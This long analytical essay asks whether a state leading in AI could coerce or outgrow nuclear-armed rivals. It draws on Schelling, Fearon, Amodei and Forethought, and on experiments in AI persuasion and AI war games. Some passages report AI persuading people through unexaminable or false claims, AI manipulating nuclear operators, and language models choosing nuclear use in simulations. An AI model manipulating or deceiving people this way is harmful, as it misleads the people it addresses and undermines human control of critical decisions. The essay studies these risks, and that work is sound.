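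A country might find it hard to answer some attacks with nuclear weapons, even if they threatened its survival. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagines an army of millions or billions of autonomous drones, directed by powerful AI, that no existing military could defeat. He ranks such an attack between conventional and nuclear attacks in severity. He suggests that an attacker might call the defender's bluff, because it is unclear whether a democracy would use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm, even one with a substantial chance of conquering it.

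Invading with a drone swarm goes further than salami tactics because it threatens the homeland, which Schelling thought a state could credibly threaten to defend without explaining why. The attacker would be betting that the defender cared more about the type of weapon used than about losing the country. That bet might look better if the drones killed few people and occupied territory gradually, but the attacker would still be betting against a nuclear threat to defend the homeland, usually the easiest kind to believe.

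### Deniable disruption

A leader could also weaken a rival without making any demands. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes automated "grey zone" attacks (hostile acts short of open war) that would reduce the rival's industrial output, slow its economic growth and hold back its military research. Each attack could be small enough for the leader to deny, but together they would widen the gap between the two countries until the leader was dominant.

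AI could make such a campaign much larger, because the work would no longer depend on a limited number of skilled people. AI might also choose targets whose failure would look like bad luck or poor maintenance. Losing a week's production at a factory to a software failure is hardly a reason for nuclear war, particularly if engineers cannot agree on whether there was an attack. The victim's government would have to explain to its public and to other states why it was threatening millions of people over what looked like an industrial fault.

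However, a state cannot easily offer to stop attacks in exchange for a concession while denying that it is making them. If it hints that it is responsible so that it can bargain, it gives the victim someone to retaliate against. Deniable disruption is therefore better suited to wearing a rival down than to making it meet a particular demand.

A sabotage campaign also becomes harder to deny as it grows. One unexplained failure proves little, but a government whose factories and laboratories kept failing would look for a cause, and only one state might be capable of causing so many failures. The government could respond without proof or in ways short of nuclear retaliation, for instance by seizing the leader's assets or sabotaging its data centres. Attacks on military research are also dangerous because a victim that found intruders in networks connected to its nuclear forces might take them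 for the opening of a first strike and have very little time to decide how to respond.

### Dependence on the leader's goods and AI

Schelling observes that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force, because turning off the water and electricity also works, if more slowly, and is less likely to start a fight. A blockade has the same advantage over an invasion. It does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second, so the victim has no obvious moment to strike back. The side that refuses to give in also seems partly to blame for the eventual suffering.

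Schelling gives an example from June 1945, when French forces under Charles de Gaulle had occupied part of northern Italy and said they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman did not try to force them out, but told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The French depended entirely on those supplies, and the message worked. Schelling calls the pressure "nonhostile" because it was not quite capable of provoking a military response.

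A country that depended on the leader's AI could be vulnerable in the same way. Its hospitals, power companies and ministries might all run on AI systems in the leader's data centres, and its factories might need foreign robots and spare parts. The leader could slow these services down or withhold the next upgrade, and could present either as a commercial decision. To reverse this, the country would have to compel the leader to act, and Schelling explains why a huge threat is a poor way to compel someone. A person who threatens to throw a bomb unless someone else moves isn't believable until he throws it, and then the damage is done. A threat to destroy cities unless a supplier restored its software would have this weakness in an extreme form.

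*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers the smaller nuclear powers especially exposed because most of them are less self-sufficient than China or Russia. It cites China's influence over North Korea, which comes from controlling North Korea's coal and food imports. However, this influence has not led North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons.

Truman's success may also be weak evidence about nuclear states. De Gaulle had no nuclear weapons, the frontier change he was giving up was minor, and he would depend on his American allies for much else. A leader that used the same method to demand disarmament would be asking for what its rival most needed to keep. Pressure that began as a trade dispute could also threaten the regime if it left people without food or electricity, and the government might then stop caring whether anyone had formally attacked it.

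This kind of leverage partly conflicts with outgrowing. Davidson's leader has to keep its technology at home so that other countries cannot copy it, but a leader that wants others to depend on its technology has to sell it to them. Renting out AI from domestic data centres would reduce the conflict because customers would never hold the system itself, although they could still learn from its outputs. The laggard could also refuse foreign AI to keep its freedom of action, but its economy would fall further behind.

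### Persuading publics and leaders

Persuasion differs from the other methods because, if it works completely, the victim doesn't realise that it has lost anything. Amodei raises this possibility in reply to people who expect nuclear weapons to prevent conquest by AI-enabled armies. He first questions whether the weapons would remain usable, since powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear systems or attack the satellites that detect launches. He then suggests that AI surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without ever presenting "a clear moment where it's obvious what is going on" and a nuclear response would seem appropriate. He does not claim that this is likely, and he allows that deterrence may continue to work, but he thinks the stakes are too high to count on it.

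He says little about how one country would do this to another. He expects that a personalised AI agent could change nearly all of someone's opinions after getting to know them over months or years. But he describes surveillance and propaganda mainly as tools that governments use to control their own people. A foreign state would first need access to the rival's communications and a way into its citizens' daily lives. The rival could block foreign AI systems, as China already blocks many foreign websites, though this would be harder for a country that had come to rely on the leader's AI.

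The best experimental evidence on AI persuasion concerns much shorter encounters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026 and covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

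The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers paid the debaters to research the issues, let them choose the positions and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Most of the debaters later tried again, after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

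| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, compared with the control group | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

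The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true. Participants mostly could not tell when their partner gave them false information.

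In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

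Changing a government's position on a vital interest would be much harder than persuading these participants. They were volunteers who had little to lose by changing their minds, and nobody argued the other side. Senior officials know more about their own country's security, and AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. Officials have colleagues who disagree with them, and they may lose their careers if they are wrong. A foreign government would also struggle to get a rival's defence minister to talk to its AI for 14 minutes.

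The experiments also didn't test whether repeated conversations would make the effects last, and Amodei's scenario depends on influence over months or years. A leader might only have to convince a government that the current demand didn't involve a vital interest, rather than persuade it to surrender one. Doubt among a few advisers, or a public unwilling to risk war, could delay a decision until the opportunity to resist had passed.

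*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* replies that leaders will have AI advisers of their own. It tentatively predicts that extremely persuasive AI will work well on people without such help, but argues that defensive systems would stop it from manipulating decision-makers at will, because leaders would trust their own systems more and those systems would have the advantage of arguing for the truth.

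The findings of Hackenburg and colleagues support only part of this reply. If AI persuades people by producing more claims than they can examine, an adviser that checks and answers claims at the same speed should help a great deal. But false claims persuaded unaided audiences about as well as true ones, so the adviser would have to expose the falsehoods, and the person it advises would have to listen. A laggard would also need a system it could trust. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI could defend against propaganda, and a laggard by definition has something weaker. If it rented a better adviser from the leader, the leader might influence the advice. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about domestic politics, where companies that build persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for.

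However, an AI adviser may not need to match the leader's AI in every respect. It could simply warn that several minor concessions added up to a major one, and a government can act on that warning without winning an argument about each concession. A government also needs no AI to refuse to negotiate through a foreign AI system.

### How the risks of small demands add up

Suppose a leader makes twenty demands, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing nuclear escalation. The chance that none of them does is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent, so the whole campaign carries a risk of about 18 per cent.

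| Risk from each demand | Risk over twenty demands |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 3.4% | 50% |
| 5% | 64% |

Whether this is better than making one large demand depends on how risky that demand would be. If it carried a 50 per cent risk, splitting it into twenty smaller demands would reduce the total risk as long as each carried less than 3.4 per cent. If it carried a 20 per cent risk and each of the twenty carried 1 per cent, the total would still be 18 per cent, and the leader would gain almost nothing. Forty demands at half a per cent each would also add up to 18 per cent. Splitting helps substantially only if the risk falls faster than the size of the demand, which requires each demand to stay far below the nuclear threshold.

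The leader cannot observe that threshold, and a record of success is weaker evidence of where it lies than the leader might think. Even if each demand really carried a 5 per cent risk, the leader would have a 36 per cent chance of making twenty without an incident. A confident leader might take such a run as proof that its rival would tolerate anything. The leader could also take on a large total risk without ever deciding to. After each success, the earlier dangers are over and the next demand again appears to carry only a small risk, so a government that would have rejected an 18 per cent risk at the start might accept it one demand at a time.

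Independence is the least realistic assumption in this calculation. The outcomes might all depend on a single hidden fact, such as whether the laggard's ruler would use nuclear weapons over anything short of an invasion. If such a fact decided every outcome, the first demand would reveal it, and the total risk would be only 1 per cent. Concessions might also accustom a government to conceding, or leave it too weak to resist.

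But later demands would usually threaten things the rival values more. The rival would also have seen the pattern, and its leaders might fear that another concession would cost them their positions. If the risk began at 1 per cent and rose by one percentage point with each demand, the cumulative risk over twenty demands would be about 90 per cent. A leader could avoid this by stopping early, but it would then have won only minor concessions and its rival would still be independent.

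The laggard can deliberately raise the risk of war. Schelling suggests that a state which cannot defend every detail of its commitments may benefit from a reputation for occasionally being unreasonable. He compares this to an occasional booby trap where nobody can build a reliable tripwire. If such a reputation raised the risk from each demand from 1 to 5 per cent, the total risk would rise from 18 to 64 per cent. The laggard would face the same risk of war as the leader, and how much risk each side would accept depends on how much it cares about the dispute.

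*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that escalation management would need AI that could accurately simulate or manipulate the rival's decisions and provide deniable means of coercion. Better prediction would help a leader choose which small steps to take. But the rival's ruler may not know what he would do in a crisis until he is in one, and his decision could depend on a false alarm or a quarrel with his generals that day. AI might estimate the risk that he would escalate more accurately than people can, but still be unable to reduce it to nearly zero.

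## The case that a surviving arsenal still limits the leader

A leader that cannot reduce the risk of nuclear escalation to nearly zero has to decide how much risk each demand is worth. Those who think nuclear weapons would still restrain the leader accept that AI could make it far richer and better armed than its rivals, but they doubt that either advantage would make it willing to lose its own cities.

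### Why resolve matters more than strength

A simple inequality shows why Schelling and Jervis thought that nerve counts for more than strength between nuclear states. It makes sense for a leader to press a demand only if

G > p × C

Here G is what the leader would gain, C is what it would lose if the other side destroyed some of its cities, and p is the chance that pressing the demand leads to nuclear use. If C is 1,000 units, a demand worth 10 units is worth pressing only when the risk is below 1 per cent. (Strictly, the leader gets G only if no war follows, which makes the acceptable risk slightly lower.)

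If the laggard would lose L by giving in to the demand and D in a nuclear war, it does better to resist as long as the risk of war is below L/D. The leader does better to stop once the risk exceeds G/C. Whichever side has the higher ratio can therefore keep raising the risk, for example by putting its forces on alert, until the other backs down. The table uses invented values, with C and D both set at 1,000.

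| Demand | Most risk the leader would accept (G/C) | Most risk the laggard would accept (L/D) | Side that gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing rights near a reef | 0.5% | 0.2% | Laggard |
| A disputed island | 2% | 3% | Leader |
| Nuclear disarmament | 15% | 60% | Leader |

The laggard holds out longest against a demand to disarm, because disarming would remove its protection against every later demand. In practice, neither government knows the other's ratio and both have reason to exaggerate their own, so such a contest can end in a war that neither wanted.

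Extra wealth does little to make the leader harder to deter, because it does not make cities harder to destroy and it gives the country more to lose. Better conventional weapons do not help much either, because a state can use nuclear weapons against an enemy's population without defeating its army first. Schelling thought this was what made nuclear weapons revolutionary. Before 1945, winning on the battlefield usually protected a state's own people, but a laggard with a secure second strike can lose every battle and still destroy the winner's cities.

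The leader could lower C by intercepting some of the laggard's missiles or destroying some of them first. This would matter even if many weapons survived, on the damage-limitation view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If C fell from 1,000 to 500 in the table, the leader would accept a 4 per cent risk over the island, and the laggard would give way. Over disarmament, the leader would accept a risk of about 30 per cent, still only half of what the laggard would accept. Partial defences might therefore let the leader win some of the closer contests, but not disarm its rival.

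### Fearon on territory and the nuclear auction

The political scientist James Fearon applies this reasoning to AI in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He uses "AGI" for everything from today's language models to superintelligence, so his argument does not depend on how capable AI becomes. His central claim is that AGI will not make it much easier to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state. An attacker with swarms of AI-directed drones would still be in danger if it invaded a country that could destroy some of the attacker's cities.

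Fearon compares intense conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons existed to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. He thinks conflict between nuclear powers is an auction, in which each side bids by raising the risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. A side that is losing the conventional war can still bid, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as the strength of its conventional forces. The danger of nuclear war remains, and it is greatest where the states involved care most, as they have over Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan.

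Fearon argues that, even without AGI, a defender would have many ways to protect its ability to bid from an attacker's AI. It could isolate its command networks from all others and give its forces randomised code tables on paper. It could program missiles before launch so that nobody could interfere with their guidance afterwards, though he admits this would be dangerous. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the defender could move its missile submarines into a large lake such as Baikal or Superior, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters.

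A state facing near-perfect missile defences could still strike the leader without missiles. It could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities in advance, and Fearon notes that traffickers move huge volumes of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them. It could also release uncrewed underwater vehicles from submarines or merchant ships near major ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, which it might be able to hide on the seabed. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds more desperate possibilities, including an engineered pathogen and a huge bomb that would spread so much fallout that its owner could set it off on its own territory.

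Some of these methods would create new dangers. If the leader found a hidden bomb in one of its cities during peacetime, the discovery might start the war the bomb was meant to prevent. A state that relied on a pathogen would be threatening its own people too, which would make the threat harder to believe. But the leader would still have to be confident of stopping every method, because the laggard would need only one to work.

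Fearon also doubts that the leader could use AI to work out how far it could safely push, because wars result from so many interacting events that no system could gather the information needed to predict them. He does not expect AGI to be able to predict whether a war between the United States and China would become nuclear, any more than it could predict next week's winning lottery numbers. AGI could estimate the probability, but there have been hardly any real cases to test the estimate against, so the leader could not know whether it was accurate.

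This is a problem for escalation management, which depends on such predictions. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches a similar conclusion about war in general. He argues that AGI might identify the best gamble available to a commander, but it would still be a gamble. His example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The plan worked brilliantly, but if the French and British generals had understood it sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army.

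Fearon makes one large exception, for AI that could brainwash or blackmail a state's leaders. He does not know what a state could do against such AI, and suspects that nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser worries. He considers it fanciful that AI could get huge majorities of people to believe whatever its owner wanted.

### What Fearon concedes

Fearon expects AGI to change conventional war. The first state to exploit it might seize territory of marginal value, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. He is more worried that AGI will help individuals and small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. If it let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. He worries slightly less about states, because they fear retaliation and cannot easily protect their own populations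 from a disease they release. He also expects AGI to improve propaganda that spreads distrust until governments and societies can no longer act together.

The spread of such weapons would not by itself help a leader dominate anyone. A small group with no territory to lose is hard to deter, but it threatens the leader as much as the laggard. Poorer states might even gain another cheap deterrent.

Subversion is a more serious concession, because a leader could direct it at a particular rival. That rival's government might lose the ability to run the country even if it suffered no clear attack. Fearon expects propaganda to produce scepticism and division more than obedience, so the leader might face a chaotic nuclear state instead of a compliant one. That chaos might make an unauthorised launch more likely.

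Fearon concludes that states cannot use new weapons or greater productivity to gain control of territory or governments through military action. He therefore sees less reason for them to race towards AGI or attack each other's projects. His argument counters the claim that a leader could conquer a nuclear state, but not Davidson's claim that the leader could outgrow that state without attacking it.

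### Dominance that leaves the arsenals alone

In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez asked Winter-Levy and Lalwani whether a state with superintelligent AI could coerce its nuclear-armed peers by economic, informational or cyber means, without touching their arsenals. Winter-Levy thought it certainly possible that new technologies would get around nuclear weapons, but he expected deterrence to keep constraining the leader as long as its rivals could still devastate its cities. He called the results of past sanctions, influence operations and cyberattacks against nuclear-armed states extremely mixed, "to put it very generously".

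Winter-Levy's answer is more cautious than Fearon's. He said that there "may still be limits" on what a much richer state could do, and did not claim to know where they lie. He also relied on the record of tools that predate advanced AI. A leader might be able to disrupt a rival's economy far more thoroughly than any past sanctions or cyberattack did. Judging by the inequality, this would only partly help, because more damaging pressure would come closer to the laggard's vital interests and so raise p.

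Winter-Levy and Lalwani had already set out their broader position in the *Foreign Affairs* article "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?". They told 80,000 Hours that the outcome of the AI competition depends on whether second-strike forces survive. If those forces survive, AI may bring large economic and military advantages, but fear of nuclear retaliation will still restrain states. Without them, AI could give one state an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate the others. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the forces will probably survive, except perhaps in a takeoff too fast for states to adapt to.

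They expect the result to be dangerous. A state that feared for its arsenal might drive its missile launchers faster or send them fewer signals. These steps, like delegating launch authority, protect the deterrent but make an accident more likely. Because an accident can happen in any crisis, the steps would raise p for every demand, even a trivial one. The leader would have more reason to hold back, but the people of both countries would be less safe.

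### Vietnam, Afghanistan and political control

Winter-Levy distinguished technological superiority from political control, citing Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States failed to impose its preferences after about two decades of trying in each. Weisiger makes the same argument about Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed to establish the kind of government it wanted, but not for lack of military power. He adds that AI propaganda could make an occupation harder, because people who suspected that any message favourable to the enemy came from its AI might become more determined to resist.

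None of these opponents had nuclear weapons, so the limit these wars show is separate from deterrence. American forces and their Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001, but the United States then failed at the slower task of building a government that could survive without American troops. Popular resistance defeated the occupation without the help of a nuclear arsenal, which might have deterred the invasion. A leader that wanted to govern a nuclear-armed rival would have to overcome both the rival's arsenal and popular resistance.

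But advanced AI might make occupation much easier. Americans turned against these wars partly because of the casualties and the cost. A mostly robotic occupying force would lose few soldiers, and a leader with most of the world's output could afford to stay indefinitely. AI surveillance might also find insurgents who could once have hidden among civilians. The United States also fought under constraints unrelated to technology. It never invaded North Vietnam, partly because it feared that China would enter the war.

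A leader might not need to govern its rivals, because Pimpale's test requires only that it stop them from developing stronger technology. It could destroy a laboratory without the cooperation of the people who live nearby. Vietnam and Afghanistan are therefore reasonable evidence that complete world domination, as Bostrom defines it, is hard to achieve, but they are little evidence about this narrower kind of dominance. To prevent it, the laggard would have to rely mainly on its nuclear weapons, and its government would have to persuade the leader that an attack on its AI industry was an attack on a vital interest.

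### Interests too small for a nuclear threat

Those who argue that a surviving arsenal still limits the leader, including Weisiger, mostly agree that it protects only vital interests. Recent wars support this view. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Ukraine has struck targets related to Russia's nuclear capabilities, and that Iran has aimed missiles and drones at Israeli cities and nuclear facilities. India and Pakistan struck deep inside each other's territory in May 2025, although both have nuclear weapons.

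The defenders can reply that none of these attacks came close to conquering a nuclear-armed state. A leader that won every minor dispute would be powerful, but it would not rule its rivals. The defenders can also deny that minor disputes are safe. If Johnson is right that small conflicts can get out of control, p stays above zero however little is at stake.

Outgrowing is harder for them to answer. A leader that simply grows makes no demand, so p is close to zero while G could be most of the world's future output. The laggard might also be slow to see what it was losing. Winter-Levy observed that governments know what nuclear war looks like, but can only guess what life would be like if another state won the AI race, or whether it would be so bad. He was explaining why a state tempted to strike first would hesitate, but the same uncertainty would make a laggard hesitate too.

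Growth alone would not make the laggard obey, though. If the leader later wanted the laggard to disarm, abandon its AI research or change its government, the leader would have to demand it, and the leader's own cities would be as vulnerable to nuclear attack as before.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A laggard that launched its nuclear weapons would almost certainly be destroyed in return. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives this as one reason why nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed state are usually ineffective. Carrying them out would be irrational, so the target may not believe them. The long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons makes such threats even less believable. That argument is about states that use nuclear threats to get their way, but a state defending its own territory faces a similar problem. Once the leader's army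 had crossed the border, a nuclear strike might destroy the leader's cities without saving the defender.

The usual reply is that the threat can work even if the leader thinks the laggard will probably not carry it out. Karl Mueller writes in another chapter of the RAND collection that even a small chance of catastrophic loss is likely to be taken seriously. In the table, the leader will accept no more than a 15 per cent risk of nuclear war to disarm its rival. It should therefore hold back even if it thinks the laggard is four times as likely to surrender as to fight, because the chance of nuclear war is then 20 per cent. The laggard can also raise the risk gradually, as in Fearon's auction, instead of either surrendering or launching everything.

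A ruler who expects to be killed or imprisoned after a defeat may also see surrender as almost as bad as nuclear war, even if his citizens do not. The leader could offer him and his generals safe exile, but they would have to trust its promise after giving up the weapons that protected them.

A laggard could make its nuclear threat more believable by automating the decision to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz gave British members of parliament and the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that help Estonia. Participants found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated its launch. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a related experiment with 800 British citizens in September 2023, about half of whom received the automated version. The paper calls Britain a demanding test because it could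 retaliate with its own nuclear weapons.

These are answers to a hypothetical question, and a cabinet in a real crisis might react differently. The experiments also do not show that automation favours the defender. Russia is the aggressor in the scenario, and an AI leader could automate its own threats in the same way, in which case a false alarm could start a war without anyone ordering it.

### A leader with less to fear from losing cities

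The argument assumes that losing cities would be a catastrophe for whoever makes the leader's decisions. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* questioned whether this holds for a state run by AI. Its data centres could be widely dispersed, and it could use backups to restore any AI systems lost in an attack. Such a state might accept losing 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the surviving 1 per cent could rebuild and then expand without opposition.

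How serious this is depends partly on how fast the economy grows. Recovering from a 99 per cent loss takes between six and seven doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every 30 years, that would take about two centuries. It would take less than seven years if output doubled every year, and less than seven weeks if output doubled every week, which Davidson thinks might eventually be possible. Fast growth could therefore greatly reduce the material part of C, but not the loss of life.

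The essay's author agreed with much of the objection and extended it to states run by people. The author thought that a state needs a smaller lead before it will strike if it cares mostly about the distant future, tolerates risk or can easily rebuild. A democracy that valued its citizens would need to be almost certain of winning without losses. But automation could give a government less reason to protect its citizens, because the government would no longer need their labour. The author thought that rulers who were themselves safe might then take more risks in disputes over resources, such as a larger share of the Moon's surface, and considered this more likely than a deliberate nuclear attack.

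*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set language models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Over 21 games, the models used tactical nuclear weapons on 28 turns when the opponent still had a chance to respond, and the opponent de-escalated after only four of them. The paper concludes that nuclear use gained territory but rarely made an opponent back down.

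The models had no cities or people to lose, so the games are weak evidence of how an AI system would act if it had something at stake. The count also starts only after a model has used a nuclear weapon, so it omits any case where fear of retaliation stopped a model from attacking. But the result still matters for Fearon's auction, because using a few nuclear weapons is one way to bid. A laggard that fired a single weapon to show its resolve might get no concession from a leader that had delegated its decisions to systems like these.

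Defenders of the limit have two answers to the wider objection. First, a laggard can aim at whatever the leader's rulers value, such as their bunkers, chip factories or power stations. It would have to know what they valued and be able to reach it, which dispersal and backups would make harder. Second, the commenter's scenario assumes nobody else is left to oppose the survivor. If several states had nuclear weapons, a leader that destroyed one rival and lost 99 per cent of its own economy would be at the mercy of those that had stayed out of the war.

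## How large a lead would a fast takeoff give, and how soon would it become material power?

Both sides usually picture a leader already far ahead of its rivals. But people measure AI leads in months, and six months can be a large advantage or almost none, depending on how fast AI is improving. Software could improve very quickly once a takeoff began, but factories, power stations and armies would take longer to build up.

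### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

Suppose two states follow the same path of growth and the leader is L months ahead. If some quantity doubles every d months, then

leader's amount ÷ laggard's amount = 2^(L/d)

If the quantity doubles every month, a six-month lead gives the leader 64 times as much as the laggard. If it doubles every four months, the same lead gives the leader 2.8 times as much, and if it doubles every year, only 1.4 times.

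| What is growing | Doubling time | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Effective computing power in a scenario like AI 2027 | About 9 days | 1,000,000 times |
| Anything that doubles monthly | 1 month | 64 times |
| AI research effort at the rates of early 2025 | 2.6 months | 5 times |
| Anything that doubles every four months | 4 months | 2.8 times |
| Self-replicating factories, on Davidson's first guess | 1 year | 1.4 times |
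| World output at its recent rate | 30 years | 1.01 times |

The top row comes from Davidson's estimate, in an exchange with Kokotajlo about Forethought's essay, that six months could mean a millionfold difference in effective computing power. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, so each would take roughly nine days.

A state could therefore be overwhelmingly ahead in software while its industry was barely ahead. A factor of 1.4 is smaller than many existing differences between countries. A laggard that started with twice the leader's industrial base would still have more factories six months into the leader's boom.

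The formula assumes that the laggard can follow at the same speed. If the leader's AI doubled in capability every four months and the laggard's every five, the advantage from a six-month lead would grow from 2.8 times the laggard's capability to 6.5 times over two years. The advantage shrinks when growth slows. If AI software reached a ceiling, the laggard would catch up L months after the leader reached it. A huge software lead could therefore be brief, unless the leader used it to hold the laggard back or to gain something more lasting.

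A lead in computing power also translates into a smaller lead in research output, and a still smaller one in weapons. Davidson compared his millionfold difference to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each faster and cleverer. That is an enormous advantage, but it would produce much less than a million times as much research.

### Software, chips and factories

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper, explains how progress might speed up in software and then in technology generally and in industry. It starts from the trends of early 2025. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these made effective training compute grow more than tenfold a year. The cost of running a model of a given quality was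 also falling about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running models was growing 2.5-fold. If AI systems could do the work of human researchers, these last two trends would let the number of "AI researchers" grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 per cent a year.

Software could speed up first because better algorithms do not require new factories. But the feedback from AI doing AI research sustains itself only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the efficiency of the software. If one generation of AI systems doubled the performance of the next, but that generation managed only a 1.5-fold gain, the burst would fade almost immediately. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be rising faster than optimisation power. The paper puts the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even, based on how software in various fields has responded to research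 effort. It also finds plenty of room for improvement, because on some measures people learn about 100,000 times more efficiently than language models.

The paper estimates that the software loop, if it took off, could add a millionfold gain in effective training compute within a decade, on top of the gain from continued scaling. Davidson's gap between a leader and a laggard six months behind is also a millionfold. A six-month lead would be that large only if the leader made the equivalent of the entire extra gain while the laggard had barely begun. This is possible, since the paper says most of a decade's growth could fall within a short period, but it is an extreme case even by the standards of people who expect an intelligence explosion.

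AI could also help design better chips and build more of them, which would run more AI. This loop should be slower because it depends on chip factories and power stations. The paper projects that the computing power available for training and for running AI will grow about 2.5-fold a year over the decade. At that rate it doubles every nine months, and a six-month lead amounts to 1.6 times as much computing power. The paper also projects that training runs will grow another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on electricity and chip production. These figures extend existing trends and don't include the extra growth from an industrial explosion, in which power stations and chips would be made far more quickly.

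More AI research effort would speed up technology in general, but with steeply diminishing returns. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. In the paper's model, research effort has to grow 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of technological progress. Ten-million-fold growth, nearly 17,000 times as much, would produce just over three centuries' worth. Physical experiments would slow progress further, so the paper raises the requirement for a century's progress to 10,000-fold. It still argues that a century of progress in ten years is more likely than not.

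In a fast takeoff, mathematics, computer science and any field that can rely on simulation would advance fastest, while drug trials and particle physics would lag. This suggests that a military's hacking tools and planning software would improve well before its submarines or missile interceptors.

Industry comes last, because factories cannot build more factories by themselves until AI and robots can do nearly all skilled work. The paper estimates from current manufacturing rates that output could then double every few years or even every few months. Some living things reproduce within days or weeks, which the paper cites as evidence that still faster growth is physically possible. But it describes today's general-purpose robots as very clumsy, and people would have to help build the first good ones. It therefore argues that industrial growth would probably begin fairly gradually.

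The value of a software lead depends on how much the intelligence and industrial explosions overlap. Kokotajlo expected them to blur together. Davidson thought it was hard to know whether physical capital would double in under three months so soon after the software explosion, but found this more plausible if the software explosion came later, because robotics would have had more time to improve.

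### How quickly self-replicating capital could grow

Davidson's clearest illustration of the industrial stage, in an appendix to Forethought's essay, is a company that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital that can build copies of itself. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. After eight doublings the company would have $256 trillion, and after nine it would have $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. If the company had nine months before a competitor caught up in AI, its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world in that time.

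Davidson thought this unlikely. His first guess was that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI, so the nine doublings would take about nine years. In a later note, he wrote that he should have considered AI's capabilities at the end of the software explosion, which could far exceed AGI's, and that he now finds sufficiently fast doubling more plausible. He did not give a new estimate of the doubling time in the note. Even if capital doubled every three months, the company would need more than two years.

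A large state would start from a much better position. If the United States owned a quarter of the world's capital, in line with its share of output, it would have about $100 trillion against $300 trillion elsewhere. It would need to triple its capital to pass everyone else, which takes about 19 months at one-year doublings if nobody else grows. But other countries would start growing before then. If they began the same growth six months after the United States, its capital would increase relative to theirs by at most a factor of 1.4, and it needs a factor of three. For a six-month head start to be enough, the doubling time would have to be under 3.8 months. In practice the threshold would be harder to meet, because much existing capital consists of houses and offices, which cannot build robots.

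*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how quickly an economy could double its stock of machines, mines and power stations if labour cost nothing. It calculates this from government input–output tables, which record what every industry needs from every other. The stock would double about once a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, according to *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Forethought's interview with the researcher behind the series.

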